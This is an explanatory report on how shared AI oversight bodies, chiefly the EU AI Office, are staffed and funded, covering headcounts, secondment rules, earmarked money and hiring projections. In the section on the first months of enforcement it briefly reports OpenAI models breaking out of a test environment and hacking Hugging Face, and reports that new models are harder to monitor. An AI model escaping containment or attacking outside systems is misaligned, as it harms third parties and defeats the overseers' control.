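# How Shared AI Oversight Bodies Are Staffed and Funded

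## What it means to staff and fund a shared oversight body

A shared oversight body is an organisation that several states set up or share to assess, inspect or regulate artificial intelligence. It has no population to tax and starts without a civil service of its own, so it depends on its members to keep providing staff and money. States that agree to oversee AI together therefore also need to settle who will do the work and who will keep paying for it.

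A few such bodies exist in December 2026. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has allowed the Office to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but argues that it has too few staff for the job. A network of national AI institutes, with members in Europe, North America and Asia, works on common testing methods. Two groups of scientists, one behind the International AI Safety Report and one at the United Nations, review the evidence and publish their findings. None of these bodies can inspect AI developers worldwide. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers and published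 by the President of the Republic of Finland, asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could do something similar. The usual model for such an institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

### Four ways to get people

The simplest way to staff a shared oversight body is to hire people directly. The body pays its employees from its own budget, its managers direct them, and only the body or the employee can end the contract, within the limits of the staff rules. Some employees hold permanent posts, while others work for a fixed term, as contract agents do in the EU institutions. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Direct employment protects staff from a single displeased member, but not from a shrinking budget. For 2026, the UN General Assembly cut the regular budget by 9 per cent and the number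 of posts by 21 per cent, according to *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026), a review of the UN's finances by a former UN official.

Secondment means that a government lends an employee to the body for a fixed time and usually goes on paying the salary. The European Commission calls such a person a seconded national expert, and its *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) set the terms. *SNE recruitment* (2026) confirms that the Commission was still recruiting under these rules in February 2026. The home employer pays the salary and stays responsible for pension and social security, while the Commission normally adds a subsistence allowance. The expert takes instructions only from the Commission. A first secondment lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can bring it to four years, or exceptionally six. Either the Commission or the home employer can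 end it on three months' notice. In exceptional circumstances, the employer can also end it without notice if its "essential interests" so require, which could arguably cover a ministry that wants its only AI specialist back.

A cost-free expert works at an international organisation at a member state's expense. In an ordinary secondment the host also contributes, but here it pays only for official travel, a desk and equipment. At the UN, where the term is "gratis personnel", the practice had grown to 442 people by March 1997. In a debate that month, summarised by the United Nations (1997), the Dutch representative, speaking for the European Union, defended most of these arrangements and pointed to the criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, which relied on such staff. Another delegate feared that replacing them with paid posts would exceed the budget ceiling. The United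 Nations (1997) had reported a day earlier that the Secretary-General had asked the Assembly to reaffirm a different principle, that members should collectively supply the staff for the programmes they vote for.

The Assembly mostly sided with the Secretary-General. In its resolution *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the UN General Assembly decided that lent people were no substitute for staff and that the UN should not seek them for financial reasons. The financial rule is there because a body short of money will always find a free specialist attractive, and only governments that can spare specialists can place their nationals there. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999), the instruction that put the resolution into practice, places lent experts under UN authority and bars them from taking instructions from their home governments. Either side can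 end the arrangement on one month's written notice. The instruction also gives governments two months to put forward candidates when the UN foresees a need, so an expert could leave before the UN had a list of possible successors.

The remaining way to staff a shared body is to contract out the work. The body pays an outside firm, institute or consortium to do a defined task, such as running a set of tests. The contractor employs and directs the people who do it. The body can insist only on what the contract specifies, and the arrangement ends when the contract expires or either side uses a termination clause. There are few possible contractors in AI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own; METR, which measures how far models can carry out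 substantial tasks; Irregular; and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute. AI developers also hire or invite outside evaluators, so the best-qualified contractor may already work with the company whose model the shared body needs to test.

### Three kinds of money

An assessed contribution is a member's compulsory share of the budget, set by an agreed scale. The UN MPTF Office's *Financing the UN Development System* (2025) compares it to a membership fee. The UN's scale starts from national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries, and the General Assembly normally revises it every three years. A voluntary contribution is money that a member chooses to give, often for one or a few years. Much voluntary money is earmarked, meaning the donor names its purpose and the body cannot spend it on anything else. Unearmarked voluntary money is as useful to the body as assessed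 contributions, but only for as long as it lasts.

Earmarked money made up $41.0 billion of the $67.6 billion that the UN system received in 2023, roughly double its 2010 amount. The UN MPTF Office attributes the growth to donors wanting more control over their gifts and more visibility for them. Donors to the World Health Organization (WHO) tightly earmarked 87 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2022–2023, according to WHO's funding page. Only 6.6 per cent came with no conditions.

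Suppose a shared oversight body needs €20 million for the year. Its 80 core staff cost €125,000 each. It also needs computing power for its tests and runs training workshops for national regulators. Members owe €6 million in assessed contributions but pay €5 million. One government gives €2 million with no conditions. Others give €8 million for computing and €5 million for workshops.

| Budget line | Cost (€ million) | Money that can pay for it (€ million) | Balance (€ million) |
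|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 10 | 7 (5 assessed, 2 voluntary without conditions) | −3 |
| Computing power | 6 | 8 (earmarked) | +2 |
| Workshops | 4 | 5 (earmarked) | +1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The body has received its full budget and can accurately report a funding rate of 100 per cent, but it cannot pay 24 of its 80 core staff. It has the €3 million it needs to pay them, but the donors do not allow that money to be spent on salaries. Unless they change the terms, the body will have more computing power than it planned for and fewer people to use it.

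WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that by the end of March 2025 the organisation had covered 96 per cent of its base budget, counting gifts still under negotiation, but was $317 million short for the salaries of existing staff. The shortfall was triggered by the United States' announcement in January that it would leave. WHO stopped counting on American dues, which cut the assessed income it expected for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million. American agreements for voluntary funding also ended at once, and WHO lost $259 million in unspent funds. Most of the remaining money was earmarked. Work on disease programmes and health systems had 108 per cent of its budget, while preparation for health emergencies had 62 per cent. WHO restricted travel, froze some purchasing, cut back on contractors and left the posts of retiring staff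 empty.

WHO's members had already chosen to raise dues as the remedy, from 16 per cent of the approved budget in 2020–2021 to half of the core budget by 2030–2031, according to WHO. Higher dues help only if members pay them. Health Policy Watch reported that WHO has been collecting about 70 per cent of its dues, with more than $184 million outstanding for 2025, even though persistent non-payers can lose their vote and nine members had lost theirs. The UN's own regular budget is in worse shape. Hendra puts the American debt to it at $2.036 billion in mid-2026, against a total budget of $3.45 billion for the year, and describes a diplomatic note that made a large payment conditional on nine reforms. A large member can therefore use its contribution as leverage even though it is legally required to pay.

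Hendra recommends flexible money committed for several years, which lets an organisation plan and keep its core functions going through a crisis. Hendra is a former UN official and would be expected to ask for this, but the WHO figures support the argument. The programmes with the most earmarked money were well funded, while there was no secure funding for people on the payroll.

### What evaluators do and need

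At an AI oversight body, the staff most at risk from a gap of this kind are the evaluators, who are also the hardest to replace. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, try to persuade it to break its safety rules, or repeat a developer's own tests to check the results. They do much of this on versions still in development, so that the developer can fix problems before release.

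A shared oversight body cannot do its work without access to the models. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data and the development documents. The more an evaluator can see, the more a thief could take through the evaluator's account. Developers restrict access for fear of leaked intellectual property, tampering and foreign spies, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a sound assessment. Google supported the paper, and staff from AI laboratories took part in the workshops behind it, so its attention to developers' worries is unsurprising. The worries are real, though, and are probably a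 bigger obstacle for a shared body than for a national one, because a company or its home government may suspect that an expert on loan from a rival state will report home.

Evaluators also need computing power, because they have to run a model through long tasks many times to get meaningful results. The UK's AI Security Institute, which calls itself the largest and best-funded team in its field, offers recruits "ample compute" and access to several leading models before release. Even so, it has reason to save compute, and it has published an open-source tool for deciding when an evaluation has run long enough. In October 2026 it also described recent changes to the security of its tests for dangerous capabilities and the work still to do.

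In July 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* to build the secure systems on which its researchers run their tests. The job requires someone who writes production-quality software quickly, knows cloud infrastructure and thinks like an attacker. The engineer must pass government security vetting, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, almost half the pay is a technical allowance added to the base salary. The post is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

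Each of these problems is harder to solve when the employer belongs to many states. A shared body would need its members' consent to pay well above its ordinary scale. A five-year residence rule makes sense for one country, but a body with staff from twenty would have to rely on twenty national vetting systems and persuade developers to trust all of them. The candidates are also few. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess such models as "thinner still". If an evaluator leaves on a month's notice, the body may have to stop the work until it finds a replacement.

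### Four tests of reliability

The reliability of staff and evaluation capacity depends on availability, competence, independence and durability. Availability means the people are there when the body needs them. The developer usually picks the release date, so evaluators have to be in post, with clearance and access settled, before the model is ready. A budget line for ten posts or a minister's promise of ten experts does not count as availability.

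Competence means that staff can do the body's particular work. A body can easily fill its positions without finding competent people. The Commission asks that seconded experts have three years of professional experience, but this can be administrative or legal as well as technical, and a government asked to lend someone has good reason to offer a person it can spare.

Independence means that people working for an oversight body take no instructions from their own government or from the firms they assess. The Commission and the UN both require this, but their rules don't change who pays an expert's salary or which employer the expert returns to. The Commission therefore limits the harm that divided loyalties could do. Seconded experts assist its officials and cannot fill management posts, even as stand-ins. They may not hold any financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority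 that might impair their independence, and only the Commission can approve the results of their work. No comparable practices exist yet for evaluators who earn part of their income from AI developers. A body's own employees may also have divided loyalties if they hope to work for a developer next.

Durability means that the capacity outlasts one budget or one contract. It depends mostly on money, but even a well-funded body can lose experienced staff to a tenure rule, which limits how many years a person may work for an organisation. It can also lose its test software when a contractor leaves and takes the software along.

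The four tests can conflict, most sharply in a body's first year. In 1997 the General Assembly, concerned about independence, ordered the UN to phase out most of the staff lent to it. It still allowed lent staff for urgent help with new mandates, because a new task arrives before the budget for permanent staff. Under the 1999 rules, these helpers could stay until six months after the budget's expected approval, while the UN recruited their replacements.

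## The EU AI Office: hiring its own staff

The European Commission had the same shortage of people when it created the AI Office. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates its founding to 24 January 2024, about half a year before the EU AI Act entered into force, so the Office had work to do before it had enough staff. The Commission has staffed it mostly with its own employees. Because the Office is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, it hires under the Commission's staff rules and pay scales, with money from the EU budget. All 27 member states share the Office, and none of them can recall its employees. The drawbacks have been slow growth and, for the newest posts, short contracts.

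### Headcount from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office took about two years to reach that size. In December 2024 it had only around 85 staff, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act. Voss counted only about 30 people who worked on the Act itself. The others dealt with matters such as international coordination and socially useful applications of AI. In December 2023 the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act, and Voss suspected that it was spreading them across the whole Office.

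By about September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but ten months later a Commission official put it at 145. Either the Office hired fewer people than it planned or some of its staff left, and the totals alone don't show which. The European Commission's web page for the Office, *European AI Office*, still gave "more than 125" after May 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

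Several more figures came out around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave two in a written reply to a Polish MEP, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Others appeared in the press that week, in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The New York Times added one in September, which Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

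| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | more than 140 | the whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August | over 40 | the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | 36 | the unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| 30 July | 145 | the whole Office, in six units | Soares |
| 30 July | 34 | the regulation and compliance unit | Soares |
| 30 July | 38 | the AI safety unit | Soares |
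| About 1 August | 71 | both of these units together | Politis |
| 27 September | about 40 | the AI safety unit | Uuk |

Most of the disagreement between the staff counts disappears when each is matched to the right unit. The figures from 36 to "over 40" all count the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, and all fall within a few months of each other. Staff turnover or different ways of counting staff on loan could explain the gap. The two enforcement units total 72 in one report and 71 in the other, and both reports rely on a Commission official who spoke to journalists that week.

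Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, gave Soares a lower figure of about 35 people working on enforcement. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a report by the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, describes the same 35 as the people who supervise the most powerful models. Touzet's figure therefore probably covers only the safety unit and excludes the lawyers and compliance officers outside it.

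About half of the 145 staff work outside the two enforcement units, on research, innovation policy, health and other uses of AI. The Commission could therefore reach its 2024 target for the whole Office with few people enforcing the Act. The number of enforcement staff has still more than doubled, from about 30 in December 2024 to about 72 in July 2026. The next large intake is due in 2027, so the Office will probably end 2026 close to its July size.

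### Why hiring takes so long

The Office's staff must be citizens of an EU country and willing to live in Brussels. The citizenship rule excludes most people who have built or tested a frontier model, since the largest AI companies are American and Chinese and recruit from everywhere. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small, and that those in demand often move to the United States or settle in cities such as London and Paris.

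National balance may narrow the choice further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any rule requires the Office to spread its posts across the 27 nationalities, but thought there was an unspoken political wish to do so. If Baneth is right, a strong candidate could lose out for coming from a country that already has several people in the Office. This is the weakest of the explanations because it rests on one outside expert's impression.

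The AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, pointed out that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the top AI companies, however, can earn seven figures. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to offer the right candidate more.

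The selection procedure adds months. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants published in July, candidates fill in the AI Office's own form and also register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. When a post falls vacant, Commission staff search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Only candidates who have passed the test can be hired, and passing does not guarantee a job offer. Candidates also need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a working knowledge of another.

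Uuk, who monitors the AI Office on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while waiting for the Office to process their applications. The institute wants a stronger AI Office and, as the article discloses, funds Transformer's publisher. The complaint is still plausible, because the candidates the Office most wants are also the most likely to have other offers.

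The most senior jobs took longest to fill. In about September 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the adviser in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), as enforcement began and roughly nineteen months after applications closed. For most of that time the Office was building an evaluation team without a lead scientific adviser.

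The Office has nevertheless recruited well at times. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The UK institute hired faster

Critics of the Office usually compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute. In December 2024 Voss said that the institute had over 150 staff and that one country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. His comparison counted only the 30 people in Brussels who worked on the AI Act. By August 2025 the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The entire AI Office was about half the institute's size.

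The two bodies do different jobs, so they are harder to compare than Voss suggests. The institute has no law to enforce, so it doesn't need lawyers or clerks to handle cases against companies, and nearly everyone in it can concentrate on advanced models. The AI Office has well over a hundred separate responsibilities. Still, the institute has far more people studying what the most advanced models can do. It had about 90 technical staff in London in 2025, while the AI Office's safety unit in Brussels had about 40 people a year later, some of them not technical.

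The institute's lead is partly due to its larger starting budget, which was £100 million compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Pay probably explains less of the lead than one would expect. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates, though neither body can match the AI companies. In July 2026 the institute advertised a salary range that went up to £145,000, or about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. But its engineers pay ordinary income tax and EU employees don't, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than the difference in salary.

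Openness and speed probably matter more. The institute says it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its rule for jobs that need security vetting is based on where applicants have lived, while the Commission's rule is based on citizenship. An Indian researcher who has worked in London for six years could apply for many of the institute's jobs and for none in Brussels. The British government also set the institute up outside much of its usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth compared it to a start-up within government, and although he has reason to praise it as its chair, it did grow from nothing to 250 people in about two years.

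Staff move between the two. Grosse-Holz went from London to Brussels, and at least two members of the AI Office went the other way in 2025, judging by their LinkedIn profiles. These moves are too few to show a trend, but two departures from a safety unit of about 40 people would be 5% of its staff.

Other shared bodies could copy some of the British advantages. Member states could agree to exempt a new body from their ordinary pay scales and hiring procedures. Hiring without regard to nationality would be harder to agree on, because governments that pay for a joint institution usually expect it to employ their citizens.

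### About forty contract agents for 2027

The Commission responded to the shortage by publishing a call for staff in July 2026. It expects about 40 openings in the AI Office during 2027, all for contract agents who would work on enforcing the AI Act. The call covers four kinds of job: technology specialists would develop and run model evaluations, legal officers would work on investigations, operations specialists would track dealings with companies, and paralegals would manage case files. The Commission does not say how many posts each kind would get. Even if half went to technology specialists, the Office would gain about 20 people who could test a model, and some of them would be working on audits, infrastructure or forecasting.

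The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six years. The recruits will investigate some of the world's largest companies, but their legal category is "contract staff for auxiliary tasks". This category lets the Commission hire without creating permanent posts and change the mix of skills as the technology changes.

The terms are less attractive for the recruits. An evaluator who starts in September 2027 would have a contract until August 2028, in the first year of the EU's 2028–2034 budget, the Multiannual Financial Framework. Governments and the European Parliament had not agreed on that budget when the Commission opened the call. Even if the Commission extends the contract every time, the evaluator must leave by August 2033, with six years' knowledge of how particular companies build and test their models. An AI company is an obvious next employer.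 Conflict-of-interest rules apply under the call, but they cannot keep that knowledge in the Office.

The recruitment may not happen, because the Commission made the call conditional on the EU's 2027 budget and the 2028–2034 framework, and reserved the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". Applicants had until 8 September 2026 to express interest. Specialists with offers from AI companies are unlikely to wait for these jobs unless they have a strong sense of public duty.

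So contract agents are independent of any single government, but they can stay for at most six years, which is no longer than the longest secondment allowed.

### Fifty-three posts in Brussels or 117 in the member states

The new posts follow from a change in the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, and negotiators reached a political agreement on it in May 2026. Among other things, the amendments extend the Office's supervision from AI models to more of the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots. The Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities remain responsible for the rest.

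In December 2025 the Commission gave member states estimates of the staff needed for the new supervision. Its slides appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. The Commission calculated that it would need 53 more FTE, and that it could cover 15 of them by moving people from other work. If the task stayed with national authorities, the member states would need 117 FTE between them.

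Pooling would therefore save 64 FTE, more than half of the total. Spread evenly, 117 FTE comes to just over four people in each member state. Most of the saving presumably comes from avoiding duplication, since each national authority would otherwise need its own specialists in general-purpose models, and many of them would be examining the same few products from the same few companies. In other slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that the AI Office already had the technical expertise for this work.

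The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the Commission, in support of a proposal that gives the Commission more power. The amendments also oblige national authorities to help the Office, for instance with inspections on company premises, and some of that work may not be counted in the 53. But without pooling, national authorities would probably have hired fewer than 117 people, too few for the task and with less expertise. If the Commission struggles to find AI specialists with the whole EU to recruit from, a small country is unlikely to find four of its own. Pooling also means that one budget decision in Brussels can now leave the whole EU short of supervisors, a risk the estimate doesn't include.

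Member states also asked whether the Office would be independent enough for its new role and whether it would become a separate agency. The Commission replied that it would not need to become one. The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority but is not legally one, so the Act's independence requirements for those authorities don't apply to it. In practice, the Commission's political leaders will still decide how many staff the Office gets, as they do for every other department.

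Subtracting the 15 redeployed staff from the 53 leaves 38, the number of "additional" people that journalists reported in July 2026. AP wrote that the EU was now expanding the Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, implying that they were about to start work, but Soares noted that the posts still depended on the 2027 budget. The "approximately 40" contract agents are almost certainly the same posts, rounded, since the size, year and budget condition all match, so adding the 38 to the 40 would count them twice.

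The Commission proposed to pay these staff from the support expenditure of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. Support expenditure covers the cost of running a spending programme. Digital Europe belongs to the seven-year budget that ends in 2027, so the salaries will need another source from 2028. This is one reason the call for applicants mentions two budgets.

The proposal's financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, attributes the whole budget effect to the Office's new tasks. The 38 people are there to supervise more AI systems, not to relieve the team that evaluates models, although they will join the same two units and managers may well use them for both. Christoph says the added responsibilities make the existing shortage worse.

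### How many people it would take to reach 160

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended a much larger increase, to at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models for the EU by 2030. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, a short Czech report published by AI Founders in September 2026, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number and compared it with the 36 people then in post.

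Christoph argues that the Commission's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The article does not say how many models, investigations or working hours the figure of 160 is based on, so it is hard to say whether 120 would be enough or 250 would be safer. Other proposals fall in the same range. Voss wanted over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, by analogy with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for which Virkkunen had promised 200. Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. These are informed judgements, and they may agree partly because the people making them read each other's work.

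To grow from 36 people at the end of 2026 to 160 at the end of 2030, the Office would have to add 124 people in four years, or 31 a year, if nobody leaves.

Hiring must also replace people who leave, assumed here to be one in six of those in post at the start of each year. That is a reasonable long-run figure with a six-year ceiling, because a sixth of the staff would reach their limit every year if start dates were evenly spread and nobody resigned early. In the first few years, people would leave for other reasons, such as better offers or contracts that the Commission does not renew. If *h* is the number of people hired each year, the staff at the end of a year equals five-sixths of the staff at the start plus *h*. To go from 36 to 160 in four years, *h* has to be about 46.

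The staff total would grow from 36 to 76, then 109, 137 and 160. The Office would hire 184 people and lose 60, for a net gain of 124. After 2030 it would need to hire about 27 people a year to stay at 160. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the Office has only three years and would need to hire about 55 people a year.

The size of the staffing gap depends on whom the 160 should include. The open letter compares it with the 36 people in the safety unit, but the 72 people in both enforcement units could also be a fair starting point, since supervising a model also takes lawyers and compliance officers.

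| People in post at the end of 2026 | Hires a year if nobody leaves | Hires a year if one in six leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (safety unit only) | 31 | 46 |
| 72 (both enforcement units) | 22 | 40 |

If both units count towards the target of 160 staff and one in six people leaves each year, the Office needs 40 recruits a year, the size of the 2027 intake. It would reach the target if the Commission repeated that intake every year until 2030 and the recruits worked on models as well as on their new duties. If only the safety unit counts, the Office would fall well short, because the 40 posts of 2027 include paralegals and legal officers for the other unit. The Office's record suggests that it could reach the target with both units counted. Growing from 72 to 160 means a net gain of 22 people a year, and the group enforcing the Act grew by about 26 a year between December 2024 and July 2026.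 But the Office would have to keep up nearly that pace for four years while replacing more leavers each year, under a budget that the EU has yet to settle.

### The Commission's reply and the first months of enforcement

Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual hacking ability, prompted the Polish MEP Piotr Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen gave the headcount in her reply and said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and pointed to the powers the Office was due to gain in August.

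That reasonably answers whether the Office has any expertise, but not whether 40 people are enough. The European Commission's request for 38 more suggests it thought they were not, at least for the enlarged task. As enforcement began, the Commission also reminded member states that effective enforcement depends on their giving national authorities adequate resources. This is true, but critics see the shortage in the supervision of the general-purpose models themselves, in which national authorities have no role.

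The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the Office. In one set of requests, the Office asked about the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of its informal talks.

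Requests like these suit a small staff because the Office can send much the same questions to thirty companies, which do the work of answering them. Checking the answers takes longer. Evaluating a single advanced model could occupy several of the Office's 40 or so safety specialists for weeks, unless the Office contracts out the testing.

In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, for more detail on recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

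Critics thought this was too little. Voss, usually an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. It also pointed to a legal problem that more staff would not solve. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI models escaped.

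In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and two other organisations urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

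The same staff had other work that month. The Office briefed an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups on 16 November, and on 18 November the Commission updated the AI Board, where member states coordinate enforcement. The Office had also drafted a template for organisations to assess how high-risk AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, and the Commission was collecting comments on it until January.

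## The EU AI Office: national experts on loan, scientific advisers and contracted evaluators

The AI Office also relies on people it does not employ. National governments lend it officials, 60 scientists advise it part-time, and since early 2026 outside organisations have been building tests for it under contract. These outsiders can supply skills that the Office has struggled to recruit. Some of the scientists and contractors come from the United States, Britain and Canada, and the Office's citizenship rule would prevent it from hiring most of these people. But nearly all the outsiders have another employer, which also needs their time and sometimes has an interest in the companies that the Office supervises.

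### Officials on loan

In autumn 2025 the Office was looking for a national official to join it for two years from early 2026. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) places the job in unit A4, which handles AI innovation policy. The expert would help carry out a strategy to get more companies and public services to use AI, manage a few EU-funded projects and follow trends in AI investment. The expert would also prepare material for the AI Board and act as a contact point for member states. The Commission wanted someone who understood AI technology, the AI market, public procurement and grants.

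Many national ministries have an official who could do this job, which does not involve testing models. One vacancy is weak evidence of whom the Office borrows in general. It may borrow people with rarer skills for its safety unit, although the rules on whom governments may lend make that difficult.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) limits secondment to people who have worked for their employer for at least a year and will stay on its payroll. The employer must normally be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. With special permission it can be a non-profit university or research institute. Only the Commissioner for personnel can make an exception for any other employer, such as a company. Many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced models work for AI companies, so they cannot normally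 be seconded. Applications must be submitted by the candidate's national permanent representation, which is the country's embassy to the EU, so a government can hold back a specialist it needs at home.

National experts on loan in Brussels received a daily allowance of €157.35 in 2023 on top of their home salary, according to *National expert allowances 2023* (2023) from the European Environment Agency, an EU body that applies the Commission's rules to its own seconded staff. The allowance covers weekends and holidays, so it totals about €57,400 a year. Experts from far away receive up to €888 more a month, for a maximum of about €68,100 a year. The rates rise with EU officials' pay. If salary and social security cost the home ministry another €70,000, the two employers together spend around €127,000 on one person, probably about what a direct hire would cost. Secondment saves the Commission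 money mainly because the home ministry pays part of the total.

The vacancy form also has a box for cost-free experts, who get no allowance. They are as tempting to a department short of money as they were to the UN in the 1990s. But the Commission counts them when it decides each year how many staff each department gets, which should stop a department from building up a free workforce unnoticed.

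Lent experts also have little authority in dealings with companies. For example, a cybersecurity specialist on loan from a national agency who had tested a model could attend a meeting with its developer in a delegation led by a Commission official, or alone as an observer. A director-general can let a lent expert speak alone for the Commission, but only with written instructions on the position to take. Lent experts may never negotiate or make commitments by themselves. An Office that relied heavily on them would still need enough of its own staff to lead every case.

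The loyalty rules do more than ban experts from taking instructions. Before the secondment starts, the department describes the intended duties, and the expert and the employer both confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest. They must report any later change. The expert must also declare a spouse's paid work, get permission for outside activities, and remain bound by a duty of integrity and discretion after going home. These rules work better against private interests, such as shares in an AI company, than against an expert's sense of what the ministry at home would like. The expert in unit A4 would prepare papers for a board on which their own government sits, and would probably return to that government within a few years. This does little harm in innovation policy, but it would matter more if a French official in the safety unit had to assess Mistral, the leading French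 developer.

Experts who have spent four years or more at the Commission must wait six years before a second secondment, so the Office cannot call back a good evaluator to work on a new problem during that time. The Office keeps the evaluator's work, because the EU owns all rights in what seconded experts produce.

### Sixty scientists, part-time

The scientific panel gives the Office access to much more specialised people, but for much less of their time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, and the European Commission chose the maximum. At least four-fifths must be citizens of EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have one to three members if it has a qualified applicant.

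Candidates for the scientific panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects, according to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). They also needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or ways to measure the computing power used in training. Applications closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before the Office gained its enforcement powers.

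All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, one short of the limit. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, an American who once worked at OpenAI. The national quotas did not keep out well-known specialists, although a less qualified person from a small country may have taken a stronger candidate's place. The members still come from a small professional community. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 are current or former members of one research centre there, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission made the Office's lead scientific adviser in August, is also listed as a panel member.

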